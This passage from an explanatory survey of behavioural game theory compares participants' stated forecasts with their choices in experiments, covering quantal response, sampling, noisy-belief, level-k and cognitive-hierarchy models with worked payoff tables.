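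Pęski and Stewart work out which questions a researcher can pay participants to answer without this side effect. Asking what payoff a participant expects is always safe if the researcher designs the payment properly. Asking how likely the participant's choice was to be the best one is often unsafe, whatever the payment, because the question is about the participant's own choice. In the games discussed here, players move simultaneously and researchers ask for a complete forecast of the opponent's choice, which doesn't depend on what the participant does. For such questions, an ordinary rule that rewards truthful answers, with random payment, is enough.

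There is little sign that asking people about their beliefs changes how they play one-shot games without feedback, though it might do so by making them think about the opponent. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, found that asking had mostly insignificant effects on later choices. In Polonio and Coricelli's experiment, half the participants chose first and half forecast first, and both groups followed their own forecasts equally often.

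In repeated games, however, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) found in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* that asking players for their beliefs changed the path of play, and that beliefs inferred from a statistical model could predict choices better than stated beliefs. Asking for forecasts may also have affected choices in Goeree and García-Pola's data, because their participants made forecasts in every round, for up to fifteen rounds. Without a comparison group that played the same games and made no forecasts, we cannot tell how large that effect was.

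### Forecasts are flatter than choices

Goeree and García-Pola's experiment had 141 participants in 16 sessions, six in a laboratory and ten over Zoom. Ten games (g1 to g10) had two players, and three (G1 to G3) had three players. Each player had three options in every game. The table shows the share of choices that went to the most popular option, the average probability that participants gave it, and how often their choices were the best, second-best or worst reply to their own stated belief.

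| Game | Most popular option: chosen | Most popular option: stated belief | Best reply | Second-best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 90% | 75% | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| G2 | 50% | 40% | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| G3 | 66% | 46% | 57% | 37% | 7% |
| g1 | 71% | 53% | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| g2 | 88% | 52% | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| g3 | 48% | 46% | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| g4 | 91% | 56% | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| g5 | 77% | 53% | 66% | 32% | 2% |
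| g6 | 91% | 66% | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| g7 | 65% | 60% | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| g8 | 76% | 62% | 78% | 16% | 7% |
| g9 | 58% | 43% | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| g10 | 89% | 70% | 86% | 9% | 5% |

Average beliefs differed significantly from average choices in all thirteen games, but in every game the option that participants on average thought most likely was the one that people chose most often. Participants spread their stated probabilities too evenly across the options. Averaged over the games, the most popular option received 74% of choices but only 56% of the stated probability, while the least popular received 8% of choices and 18% of the stated probability.

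Other experiments show the same pattern. Rey-Biel's participants chose the equilibrium option 80% of the time, but put the probability that others would choose it at 58%.

Some flatness in forecasts is reasonable. If you think nearly everyone will play the same option but can't tell whether it will be B or Y, the sensible forecast is about half each. That forecast will look too cautious whichever option most people play. This explanation fits a first attempt at a game better than a fifteenth, because feedback should show players which option is more popular.

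Stated beliefs could also be flat because of how people report them. Participants who lean towards the middle of the scale, as they did in the study by Danz and her colleagues, would give flat reports even if their private beliefs were exactly right. If this were the only cause, every stated probability would lie between the option's true frequency and one third. This holds in ten of the thirteen games, and in g1 the one exception is tiny. On this test alone, it would be hard to reject the explanation that people hold correct beliefs but report them with a bias.

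But to turn the true frequencies into the stated ones, the bias would have to move reports about a quarter of the way towards equal thirds in G1 and about two thirds of the way in g2, although the method and the prize were the same. The proof that no regular QRE fits g2 also doesn't use stated beliefs. So it is unlikely that people had correct beliefs and merely reported them badly, though the errors in the table probably exaggerate how wrong their beliefs were.

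### How often do people follow their own forecasts?

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker had participants play fourteen two-player games once each, with three options per player, and state their beliefs about how their opponent would play. On average, participants failed to best reply to their own stated beliefs in almost half the games. Picking at random would give a best reply a third of the time, so the stated beliefs were only weakly related to the choices. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker then fitted a single statistical model to the choices and stated beliefs together, allowing for random error in both. They still rejected the hypothesis that the same underlying beliefs produced both.

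Later experiments have mostly found somewhat higher rates. Wolff and Folli's *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* collects earlier results, including the two rates for Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker in the next table, and adds new ones. The last two rows of the table come from Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves's *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour* (2023), which varied the size of the prize.

| Experiment | Options | Best replies to own stated belief | Random choice would give |
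|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52%, or 59% when beliefs came first | 33% |
| Polonio and Coricelli | 3 | 59% | 33% |
| Goeree and García-Pola | 3 | 64% | 33% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 73% | 33% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% |
| Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, small prize | 4 | 40–50% | 25% |
| Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, large prize | 4 | 60–70% | 25% |

In Goeree and García-Pola's experiment, 63.8% of choices were the best reply to the player's stated belief, 25.6% were the second-best and 10.6% were the worst. That is the order one would expect if people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake reduces their expected payoff more. In G2, however, 43% of choices were the worst reply and only 37% were the best. If people acted on their stated beliefs, no rule that favours options with higher expected payoffs can produce that result.

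Rey-Biel's high rate is surprising because the 80 participants were students with no background in economics or experience of such experiments. They played ten games once each, with pen and paper and no feedback. Rey-Biel points to three differences from Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's design. The games were constant-sum, so the two players' payoffs always added up to £12. The payoffs were small whole numbers of pounds, with no conversion from points. Participants forecast by saying how many of the ten people in the other role would choose each option, which many people find easier than stating a probability.

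The constant sum probably matters least. Wolff and Folli list a rate of 69% for the version of this study published in 2009, only four points above the 65% they list for comparable games in which the total varied.

The type of game mattered more. In eight of the ten games, a player can find the equilibrium by repeatedly crossing out options that are worse than another option whatever the opponent does. In those games 78% of choices were best replies, compared with 51% in the other two. Here are Row's payoffs in one of those two.

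| Row's choice | Column plays L | Column plays C | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | £8 | £5 | £1 |
| M | £5 | £5 | £5 |
| D | £2 | £5 | £7 |

M, the equilibrium choice, pays £5 whatever happens. Suppose Row expects L with probability 30%, C with 50% and R with 20%. Then U pays £5.10 on average, and choosing M counts as a failure to best reply. But a careful person might well give up ten pence on average to be sure of £5. Some of the recorded failures are therefore not failures if people dislike risk, and others cost almost nothing. The rate of best replies counts a ten-pence loss the same as a five-pound loss.

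### Choosing and forecasting as different tasks

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's explanation is that people see a game differently when choosing their own action than when forecasting their opponent's. They choose as if the opponent were picking at random, but when forecasting they expect the opponent to behave as they do themselves. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggested that people pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when forecasting.

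Another of Rey-Biel's games shows how this breaks the link between belief and choice. Each cell lists Row's payoff, then Column's.

| | Column: L | Column: C | Column: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: U** | 7, 5 | 8, 4 | 9, 3 |
| **Row: M** | 5, 7 | 11, 1 | 9, 3 |
| **Row: D** | 3, 9 | 1, 11 | 10, 2 |

If Row treats Column's choice as random, Row picks M, which is then worth £8.33, compared with £8 for U and £4.67 for D. When asked to forecast Column's choice, Row sees that L is Column's best option on average and might say 60% L, 30% C and 10% R. Under that forecast, U is worth £7.50 and M £7.20, so U is the best reply to Row's stated belief, but Row chose M. In level-k terms, Row has made a level-1 choice, the best reply to random play, while expecting a level-1 opponent, to whom the best reply is a level-2 choice.

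This explanation predicts that people will look at different parts of the payoff table in the two tasks. Polonio and Coricelli tested this by tracking the eye movements of 70 students in Trento as they worked through the fourteen games of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker and four coordination games, in which both players gain by making matching choices. They then used a statistical procedure to sort the students by their eye movements.

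About a third of the students (24) looked mostly at their own payoffs when choosing and mostly at the opponent's when forecasting, as the explanation requires. They mostly made level-1 choices and expected the opponent to do the same. Another 24 studied the opponent's payoffs in both tasks. Another 14 kept comparing the two players' payoffs within the same cell, and their choices suggested they wanted high and equal payoffs for both. The last eight didn't fit any of the models.

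Only part of the second group followed their own forecasts more often, though the whole group should have. Seven students who studied the opponent's payoffs first, and looked at their own only at the end, chose best replies 79% of the time. The other 17 did so 59% of the time, no better than students outside the group. The students who used different payoffs for the two tasks did so 53% to 57% of the time.

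Comparing the games gives a better test. In some of them, the best choice against a random opponent is also the best choice against a level-1 opponent, so someone who switches views between the tasks would still best reply to their forecast by accident. In Polonio and Coricelli's results, the rate of best replies, averaged across games and roles, is about 71% where the two choices coincide and 48% where they differ. The coordination games don't explain all of this difference, because the rate where the choices coincide is still 66% without them.

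The difference is large and in the predicted direction, but it doesn't prove that people change their view of the game. When one option is best against both a random opponent and a level-1 opponent, it is also best against every mixture of the two, so people with only a vague idea of what to expect would do well in these games too.

If players see the game differently when they forecast than when they choose, having them forecast first should bring their choices closer to their forecasts. In Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment, the rate at which players best responded to their own forecasts rose from 52% to 59% when the forecast came first, but in Polonio and Coricelli's the order made no difference.

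### People who are unsure what they believe

Wolff and Folli suppose that a player who is unsure has a range of possible beliefs, some more plausible than others, and that one comes to mind at random whenever the player needs a belief. The belief behind the player's choice and the belief behind the player's report are therefore separate draws, whereas in standard theory the player uses a single belief both to choose and to forecast.

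In the simplest version, a player wins by choosing differently from an opponent who has two options, L and R, so R is the best reply if the player thinks L is more likely. Suppose that 80% of the beliefs the player might draw make L more likely, and 20% make R more likely. The player draws one belief when choosing and another, independently, when stating a belief, so the player chooses R 80% of the time and says L is more likely 80% of the time. The choice and the stated belief disagree when one draw makes L more likely and the other makes R more likely, which happens with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A player whose draws always made L more likely would never be inconsistent. In this model every choice is a best reply to the belief that produced it, and the observed failures arise because researchers measure a different belief.

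So a person asked twice, with no new information, may give two different answers. Wolff and Folli tested this by asking for the same forecast again seven seconds later. Participants often changed their answer, and the model predicted when they would. This is hard to reconcile with theories in which beliefs are fixed and only choices are noisy. The changes could also come from carelessness in moving the numbers on the screen, but that alone wouldn't explain why they were more common in some situations than in others.

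In Wolff and Folli's main experiment, people with more information did not follow their beliefs more closely. Wolff and Folli had expected that they would, and acknowledge that the model did not predict this result. The 55 participants faced 24 tasks, each with four labelled boxes. They earned €7 by choosing a different box from someone who had faced the same boxes in an earlier experiment. Before choosing, they saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier participants' choices. The rate of best replies stayed at about 68% however many they saw.

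Wolff and Folli built their model after the experiment to explain its results. In the model, information that agrees with what players already expect makes them surer, which should make their choices more consistent with their reported expectations. Information that contradicts their expectations makes them less sure, unless there is a great deal of it. When Wolff and Folli separated the two cases, they found both effects, which cancelled out on average. Two later experiments are better evidence for the model because the predictions came before the results. The link between uncertainty and inconsistency also held when they controlled for how much each mistake would have reduced the player's payoff.

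The participants in these experiments faced recorded choices, so they didn't have to work out how an opponent would reason about them. Real games may be harder because they add this uncertainty, but the experiments can't show how much harder.

### What larger stakes change

The third explanation, which underlies QRE, is that people make fewer mistakes when mistakes lower their payoffs by more. If so, raising the stakes should bring choices closer to best replies without changing what people expect. Nash equilibrium and level-k both predict that multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number has no effect on play.

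Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves tested this on just over 1,700 people, recruited online in January 2020 and January 2026. Each person played one of two games once, for real money, after two practice rounds. The payoffs were percentage chances of winning a prize. These are the chances in the simpler game.

| Own choice | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 | Other plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
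| 1 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Option 3 beats option 4 whatever the other player does, and option 2 beats option 3. A player who sees this, and expects the other player to see it too, is left with options 1 and 2, of which option 1 is then better. Reaching the same answer in the harder game takes one more step.

Some participants played for a prize of $22 and others for $2.50. Those who didn't win got $2 in either case, so the stakes were $20 or 50 cents. Based on the average belief stated by people who played for the small prize against opponents who did the same, option 1 gives a 53.6% chance of winning and option 2 gives 51.6%. Under that belief, choosing option 2 by mistake lowers expected earnings by one cent with the small prize and 40 cents with the large one.

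An opponent might play differently against someone with more to gain, so Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves had to separate a player's own stakes from the opponent's. They matched each player with the choice of someone who was playing against a third person. A person playing for $22 could therefore face the same opponents as a person playing for $2.50, and both knew what their opponents were playing for.

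Higher stakes raised the rate of best replies to stated beliefs by about 21 percentage points in the simpler game and 16 in the harder one. In the simpler game, the share of players who chose option 3 or 4 fell by 13 points. This supports the idea that many failures to best reply are mistakes that cost players little money. It also means that experiments with tiny payments, where a mistake costs a fraction of a cent, understate how well people can follow their own beliefs.

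But beliefs changed as well, which an account based only on costly mistakes doesn't predict. People with more at stake thought the opponent was less likely to choose an option that is never worth choosing, and they forecast such choices more accurately. They also took over 40% longer to decide, apparently because they were thinking harder about the game. That could make them surer of their beliefs and more likely to look at the opponent's payoffs while choosing. The experiment shows that stakes matter, but not how much of the improvement came from each of the three causes.

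How accurately people predicted their opponents' choices depended heavily on the opponents' stakes. In the simpler game, 32% of people chose option 1 when both sides played for the small prize, and 57% did when both played for the large one. People playing for the small prize expected 27% of opponents playing for the small prize to choose option 1, and 28% of opponents playing for the large one. They hardly allowed for the effect of money on the other player, although a similar change in their own stakes would have changed their own behaviour a good deal.

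These results also count against the idea that stated beliefs are just noisy versions of correct ones. If they were, the true frequencies of opponents' choices should predict people's choices better than stated beliefs do, but Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves found the opposite. In all eight of their groups, people chose an option more often the higher its expected payoff under their own stated beliefs. This pattern no longer held when the researchers calculated expected payoffs from opponents' actual choices. A logit rule based on stated beliefs had a mean squared error more than 40% lower than one based on the true frequencies.

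Participants made their choices and forecasts on the same occasion, so some may have adjusted their forecasts to justify their choices. That would make the forecasts look like better predictors than they are and raise the rate of best replies. Yet even with $22 at stake, 30% to 40% of choices were not best replies to the belief the same person had just stated.

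## What changes if beliefs are noisy but right on average?

Many of Wolff and Folli's participants gave two different forecasts of the same choice seven seconds apart. These participants have no single belief that could match the true choice frequencies, but their forecasts could still be unbiased, meaning right on average. The mildest way to relax rational expectations is to let each player draw a belief at random from an unbiased distribution and choose the best reply to it. In QRE, by contrast, beliefs are exact and choices are noisy.

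### Judging everyone by three people

Beliefs can be noisy because people see only a small sample of others' choices. In *Sampling Equilibrium, with an Application to Strategic Voting* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2003), each member of a large population sees what a few others chose, assumes that everyone behaves like that sample, and chooses the best reply. In a sampling equilibrium, the resulting choices have the same frequencies as the population that the samples came from.

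Take Ochs's game again, in which Row replies with Heads to any belief above 1/5 and Column replies with Heads to any belief below 1/2. Suppose each player sees three choices made by people in the other role. Even one Heads among the three gives Row a belief of 1/3, so Row plays Tails only after seeing no Heads at all. Column plays Heads after seeing at most one Heads. If q is Row's frequency of Heads and p is Column's, play reproduces itself when

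q = 1 − (1 − p)³ and p = (1 − q)³ + 3q(1 − q)².

The solution is about q = 0.643 and p = 0.291.

| Heads among the three choices seen | Chance that Row sees this | Row's best reply | Chance that Column sees this | Column's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.7% | Tails | 4.5% | Heads |
| 1 | 43.9% | Heads | 24.5% | Heads |
| 2 | 18.0% | Heads | 44.3% | Tails |
| 3 | 2.5% | Heads | 26.6% | Tails |

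Row's beliefs average 29%, which is correct, but no individual Row believes 29%. A Row who did would always play Heads. Rows' play is mixed because about a third of them happen to see no Heads and reply sensibly to a misleading sample.

These frequencies are close to the 61% and 30% that Ochs observed in rounds 33 to 48. Logit QRE came closer, but with a λ fitted to those same rounds. A sampling equilibrium has one adjustable parameter, the sample size, which must be a whole number. Samples of two give 62% and 38% if players split ties evenly, and samples of four give 68% and 25%. With very large samples, beliefs become nearly exact and play approaches the Nash equilibrium.

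Small samples allow only a few possible beliefs, though. If Row's prize for matching on Heads rises from 4 to 40, Row's switching point falls from 1/5 to 1/41. But the share of Heads in a sample of three is either zero or at least 1/3, so the predicted choices don't change.

Osborne and Rubinstein designed the model for elections. In a Nash equilibrium, voters know how everyone else will vote, so a single vote matters only when the leading candidates are almost tied, and nearly any result can be an equilibrium. Suppose instead that 40% of voters prefer a left candidate, 40% a right one and 20% a centrist, and each voter asks two others how they will vote. If a left voter hears that one will vote for the centrist and the other for the right candidate, they vote for the centrist to stop the right candidate. In equilibrium, about 24% of left and right voters switch to the centrist, who wins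 with 39% of the vote against 30.5% for each rival. When equal numbers of voters prefer the left and right candidates, the centrist wins if more than one voter in seven prefers the centrist.

These voters never consider that the two people they sample might be unrepresentative. As Osborne and Rubinstein acknowledge, real voters also tend to hear from people with views like their own, so their samples would not be right even on average. In Gonçalves (2022), the players are less naive. Each observation reduces their payoff, so they update their beliefs by the rules of probability and stop when another observation isn't worth the reduction. As the reduction approaches zero, the model gives a reason to expect Nash equilibrium.

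### Any noise centred on the truth

Beliefs may also vary because of imperfect memory, or because people think a game through differently each time. *Random belief equilibrium in normal form games* (Friedman and Mezzetti, 2005) does not specify why beliefs vary. In its model, each player best replies to a random belief whose distribution depends on what the others do. Friedman and Mezzetti wanted to know which Nash equilibrium remains as the noise shrinks to zero, so they put few limits on the noise. As a result, the model rules out little besides weakly dominated options, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

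Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, turned this into a theory that data can contradict more easily. (This is Evan Friedman, not the James Friedman who worked with Mezzetti.) In his noisy belief equilibrium, players best reply to beliefs that meet four conditions:

1. Beliefs can fall anywhere in the possible range, but they give positive probability to exactly those options that the others sometimes choose.
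2. The distribution of beliefs changes without jumps as the others' behaviour changes, apart from unavoidable exceptions when the others stop using an option altogether.
3. If the others choose an option more often, beliefs about that option shift upwards.
4. A belief is as likely to be too high as too low.

These conditions are enough to make predictions without a formula for the noise. In Ochs's game, if Column plays Heads 1/5 of the time, half of Row's beliefs are above 1/5 and half below, so Row plays Heads half the time. If Column plays Heads more often, Row's beliefs shift up and Row plays Heads more than half the time. The same reasoning for Column leaves only outcomes in which Row's frequency of Heads is between 1/2 and 1 and Column's is between 1/5 and 1/2, which is 15% of all possible pairs of frequencies.

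Regular QRE allows the same 15%. Friedman proved that the two theories permit the same outcomes in every two-by-two game whose only Nash equilibrium has both players mixing. We therefore can't tell from choices in one such game whether the noise is in people's beliefs or in their choices. Unlike Nash equilibrium, noisy beliefs also explain why people play Heads more often when the prize for it rises. A bigger prize lowers Row's switching point, so more of Row's beliefs land above it.

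### Where noisy beliefs and noisy choices differ

The two theories predict different choices in games with dominated options. An option is dominated if another option pays more whatever the other players do. In the worked example of QRE, D always paid Row more than U, but Row still chose U 24% of the time at λ = 1. A player who has noisy beliefs but always best responds to them would never choose U, because no belief makes U the best reply.

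Friedman suggests a more dramatic test, which adds a third option for each player to Ochs's game.

| | Column: Heads | Column: Tails | Column: Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: Heads** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |
| **Row: Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **Row: Third** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Z, −1 |

Column always loses 1 by choosing Third. Row gains from choosing Third only if Column makes that mistake. If Z is 1,000 and Column chooses Third one time in a hundred, Third is worth about 9 to Row, more than any other choice. In a QRE, Row expects such mistakes, so a large enough Z changes how the whole game is played. In a noisy belief equilibrium, neither player ever chooses Third, whatever Z is.

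At least 13% of those playing for the small prize in Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves's simpler game chose dominated options. Even one such choice refutes a theory with noise only in beliefs, so Friedman also considers a version in which players occasionally choose at random.

Neither version explains g2, the game in which 88% of people chose B. R is never better than B, and Y is better than B if some of the others might choose Y and none choose R. So everyone in a noisy belief equilibrium of g2 chooses the same option. Everyone choosing B is one such equilibrium, which regular QRE doesn't allow. But this equilibrium breaks down once a few people choose at random. If they choose R and Y equally often, players with unbiased beliefs will think Y is more common than R about half the time, and whenever they do, they will prefer Y. Far more people would then choose Y than the 6% who did. To explain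 g2, most people must believe that R is more common than Y even though the two are equally common, and unbiased beliefs can't produce that.

The theories also differ in how predictions respond to the size of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves the best reply to any belief unchanged, so neither change affects a noisy belief equilibrium. In logit QRE, multiplying payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. With λ held at the value estimated for rounds 33 to 48 of Ochs's experiment, tenfold payoffs would move the prediction from 61% and 30% to about 52% and 20%, close to Nash. More generally, Friedman proved that any regular QRE that explains behaviour in games like Ochs's must respond noticeably to multiplying payoffs or to adding a constant.

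McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (2000) found that the scale of the payoffs made no detectable difference in similar games. Noisy belief equilibrium and logit QRE fit single games about equally well, but noisy belief equilibrium is better at predicting play in one game from play in another with different stakes. However, it predicts that stakes never matter, and the larger prize did change play in Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves's experiment. Their games can be solved by crossing out dominated options, and in such games unbiased noise in beliefs alone predicts equilibrium play at any stakes. Costly observations could explain the effect, since a larger prize makes each one more worthwhile.

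### Both kinds of noise at once

People may misjudge what others will do and also respond imprecisely to their own beliefs. Osawa (2026) models both errors in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*. Each player sees a sample of k choices, calculates payoffs as if the sample were the whole population, and then chooses by the logit rule. The model approaches logit QRE as the sample grows, and sampling equilibrium as choices become more precise.

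The two kinds of noise don't simply add up. Suppose the better of two options has an 88% share under the logit rule (λ times its payoff lead equals 2). Half the players estimate from their samples that the lead is half its true size, and the other half estimate that it is one and a half times its true size. Their choice probabilities are 73% and 95%, which average 84%. The better option loses four points even though the estimates are right on average, because its share had more room to fall than to rise. Osawa calls the general effect a variance premium. Options gain when their estimated payoffs vary more from sample to sample than those of the alternatives. For large samples, the equilibrium is approximately a logit equilibrium of a game with this premium added to the payoffs.

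Small samples can reduce the number of equilibria. Consider a game in which two people each earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise. With λ = 4, logit QRE has three equilibria, including one where almost everyone plays A and one where only 2% do. If each person instead sees one other person's choice, a single equilibrium remains, with 98% playing A. A is so common because people copy it more reliably than B. Someone who sees A has 2 at stake and fails to copy it about once in 3,000 times, while someone who sees B has 1 at stake and fails to copy it about once in 56 times. Osawa shows that samples of one leave a unique equilibrium in every large-population game of this kind.

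### Asking the same question five times

Beliefs may vary across a population only because different people hold different fixed beliefs. To test whether one person's belief varies, a researcher has to ask that person about the same game repeatedly without giving them anything to learn from. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, did this with students at Columbia University and Barnard College.

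| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: U** | X, 0 | 0, 20 |
| **Player 1: D** | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

X was 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1. At X = 80 this is Ochs's game with every payoff multiplied by 20. Payoffs were percentage chances of winning $10. In the Nash equilibrium, Player 1 plays U half the time whatever the value of X, and Player 2 plays L with probability 20/(20 + X).

Participants kept one role throughout. In the first stage, they played 20 rounds, which included each of the six games twice. In the second stage, 110 of them played 40 more rounds against choices recorded in the first. Before choosing, they stated the probability that a randomly picked first-stage player had chosen a given option. Each of the six games came up five times, never twice within three rounds, and all five forecasts for a game were about the same past choices. Participants learned no results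 until the end.

On average, a person's highest and lowest forecasts for the same game were 23 percentage points apart. The gap was 25 points for people in Player 1's role and 21 for those in Player 2's. Average forecasts showed no trend over the five repetitions, and removing each person's own trend lowered the gaps only to 21 and 18 points. Forecasts varied more between people than within one person's repeated forecasts.

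Friedman and Ward conclude that people's underlying beliefs vary, and not only their reports of them. If the beliefs were fixed and people only reported them carelessly, a person's higher and lower reports would be unrelated to their choices. But when someone in Player 2's role stated a belief one point higher than usual, their chance of choosing the option it favoured rose by 0.4 to 1 percentage points. This was true even among forecasts at least 30 points from the switching point, where every report implied the same best reply. The argument assumes that choices depend on beliefs and not the reverse. Participants had to enter a forecast before choosing, and seldom revised it, but someone could still decide on an option first and then report a forecast that suited it.

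They then measured how much each kind of noise matters by removing one at a time. To remove the noise in beliefs, they replaced each person's five forecasts with their median and predicted choices from a rule with errors fitted to that person. To remove the noise in choices, they kept all five forecasts and assumed the person chose a best reply to each. The table shows the average gap between each prediction and how often people chose an option.

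| Prediction | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choices only | 11 points | 13 points |
| Noisy beliefs only | 11 points | 16 points |
| Choosing at random | 36 points | 41 points |

Four people in Player 2's role chose the worse reply almost every time. Without them, noisy beliefs did slightly better overall, with an average error of 9 points against 10. In a later version of the paper, Friedman and Ward (2025) again conclude that the two kinds of noise matter equally. But either kind can make a person switch between options, so one can stand in for the other, and the conclusion doesn't imply that each causes half of the randomness.

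Attributing all the noise to choices can lead to bad forecasts in other settings. Suppose that in the game with X = 80, Player 1 plays U 60% of the time and Player 2 plays L 40% of the time. Player 1's expected payoff is then 32 from U and 12 from D. A QRE fitted to these choices attributes the 40% who play D to errors in choosing between 32 and 12. It therefore predicts that 40% would also take 12 over 32 in a plain choice with no opponent to predict.

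### Beliefs that move correctly but start in the wrong place

The experiment also tested the conditions behind the two theories. For any given belief, participants usually chose the option with the higher expected payoff, and they chose an option more often as its expected payoff rose. For Player 1 this holds only if participants valued extra chances of winning less the more they had, which Friedman and Ward estimate was true of most of them. Beliefs also moved in the right direction from game to game, but they were not all centred on the truth.

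| X | Player 1 chose U | Player 2's median belief about U | Player 2 chose L | Player 1's median belief about L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 80% | 27% | 20% |
| 40 | 42% | 69% | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 51% | 33% | 66% | 65% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% | 74% | 70% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 74% | 70% |
| 1 | 31% | 10% | 74% | 74% |

Player 1's median beliefs were close to the truth, although the average beliefs were somewhat too near 50%. Player 2's were wrong by 18 to 30 percentage points in every game, and in the opposite direction from the flat forecasts in Goeree and García-Pola's experiment. Player 2 expected Player 1 to choose the action with the big payoff far more often than Player 1 did.

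With X = 40, the error in beliefs made the worse option more popular. Player 1 chose U only 42% of the time, so L would have given Player 2 an 11.6% chance of the prize and R only 8.4%. Yet 75% chose R, which is the sensible choice for someone who believes Player 1 plays U 69% of the time. No regular QRE or noisy belief equilibrium allows this combination of choices, because both theories predict that in a game like this, players more often choose the option that actually gives them the better chance of winning.

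Noise in reporting doesn't explain the bias. Suppose true beliefs were too high half the time, and reports were equally likely to be above or below the true belief. Then at most three quarters of the reports could be too high, because these could include all the reports from people whose belief was too high but only half of the rest. With X = 80, many more than three quarters of the reports were too high.

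Asking for forecasts changed Player 1's choices but hardly changed Player 2's. Goeree and García-Pola's design couldn't check whether asking had an effect. With X = 5, Player 1 chose U 40% of the time in the first stage and 61% in the second. Another 54 participants played both stages without stating beliefs and showed no such change. The change in Player 1's choices can't account for Player 2's bias either, because Player 1's second-stage choices were even further from what Player 2 expected.

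### An option that stands out

Friedman and Ward trace the bias to salience, meaning how much a payoff draws attention. Only Player 1 has an option that stands out, which is U when X is large and D when X is small. They suggest that both players look at Player 1's payoffs first. Player 2 can then expect Player 1 to choose the option that stands out. Player 2's payoffs are all alike, so Player 1 can predict Player 2 only by working out how Player 2 will respond to that option, which takes one more step of reasoning.

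People in Player 1's role did take longer to state their beliefs in every one of these games. Two other games gave a better test. In these, one player has a dominant option and the opponent does best by anticipating it. Everyone faced both sides of these games. When they had the dominant option themselves, people in Player 1's role put the chance that the opponent would anticipate it at 56% on average, and those in Player 2's role put it at 33%. Friedman and Ward assigned the roles at random, so the difference must come from what people had been doing in the other rounds, where those in Player 1's role had to think about an opponent's reaction and seem to have made a habit of it.

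Salience explains the bias better than it explains the noise. Friedman and Ward argue that beliefs became steadier as X rose because U stood out more. But beliefs became noisier as X fell from 10 to 1, even though D should stand out more as X falls. Salience could still explain the noise if large numbers draw more attention than large differences, but the experiment didn't test that.

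## What changes if players reason only a few steps about others?

Friedman and Ward attributed their participants' biased forecasts to the number of steps of reasoning each role required. In several theories, all beliefs come from such steps, and people are usually wrong about others because they stop reasoning too early.

The simplest is level-k, which Stahl and Wilson and, separately, Nagel introduced in the mid-1990s. A level-0 player doesn't reason at all and, in the usual version, picks every option equally often. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is level 0 and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player best replies to level 1, and so on. Goeree and García-Pola illustrate the model with this game:

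| | Column: A | Column: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Row: B** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The players want to choose differently, and each would like to be the one who chooses A. Against a level-0 player, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.5, so a level-1 player chooses A. A level-2 player expects A and chooses B, a level-3 player expects B and chooses A, and higher levels keep alternating.

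How often people play A then depends on how many there are at each level. If 30% are level 1 and 70% are level 2, the frequency of A is 30%, and other splits give every other frequency. With free level shares, no data from this game could contradict the model. Researchers therefore often assume that levels follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share of level k is e^(−τ)τ^k/k! and the one adjustable number, τ, is the average level. Half of the level-0 players choose A, and so does everyone at an odd level, which adds up to

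1/2 + (e^(−τ) − e^(−2τ))/2.

The predicted share of people choosing A is 1/2 when τ is zero or very large, and it peaks at 5/8 when τ is about 0.69. So the Poisson version fails if people choose A less than 1/2 or more than 5/8 of the time.

### Cognitive hierarchy

In the level-k model, a level-5 player is certain that everyone else is level 4, although hardly anyone is. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, gave players more sensible beliefs. A player who does k steps of thinking believes that the others are spread over levels 0 to k − 1, in their true relative proportions. The table compares the two models in the game above with τ = 1.5.

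| Level | Share of players | Level-k: expected frequency of A | Level-k: choice | Cognitive hierarchy: expected frequency of A | Cognitive hierarchy: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | none | even mix | none | even mix |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | A | 50% | A |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | B | 80% | B |
| 3 | 13% | 0% | A | 55% | A |
| 4 | 5% | 100% | B | 61% | A |
| 5 and above | 2% | 0% or 100% | A or B | 63–64% | A |

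A is the better choice whenever the other player chooses it less than two thirds of the time, so level 4 chooses B under level-k and A under cognitive hierarchy. Overall, people play A 59% of the time under level-k and 64% under cognitive hierarchy. The highest levels in the cognitive hierarchy forecast the 64% almost exactly, whereas level-k forecasts swing from one extreme to the other as the level rises.

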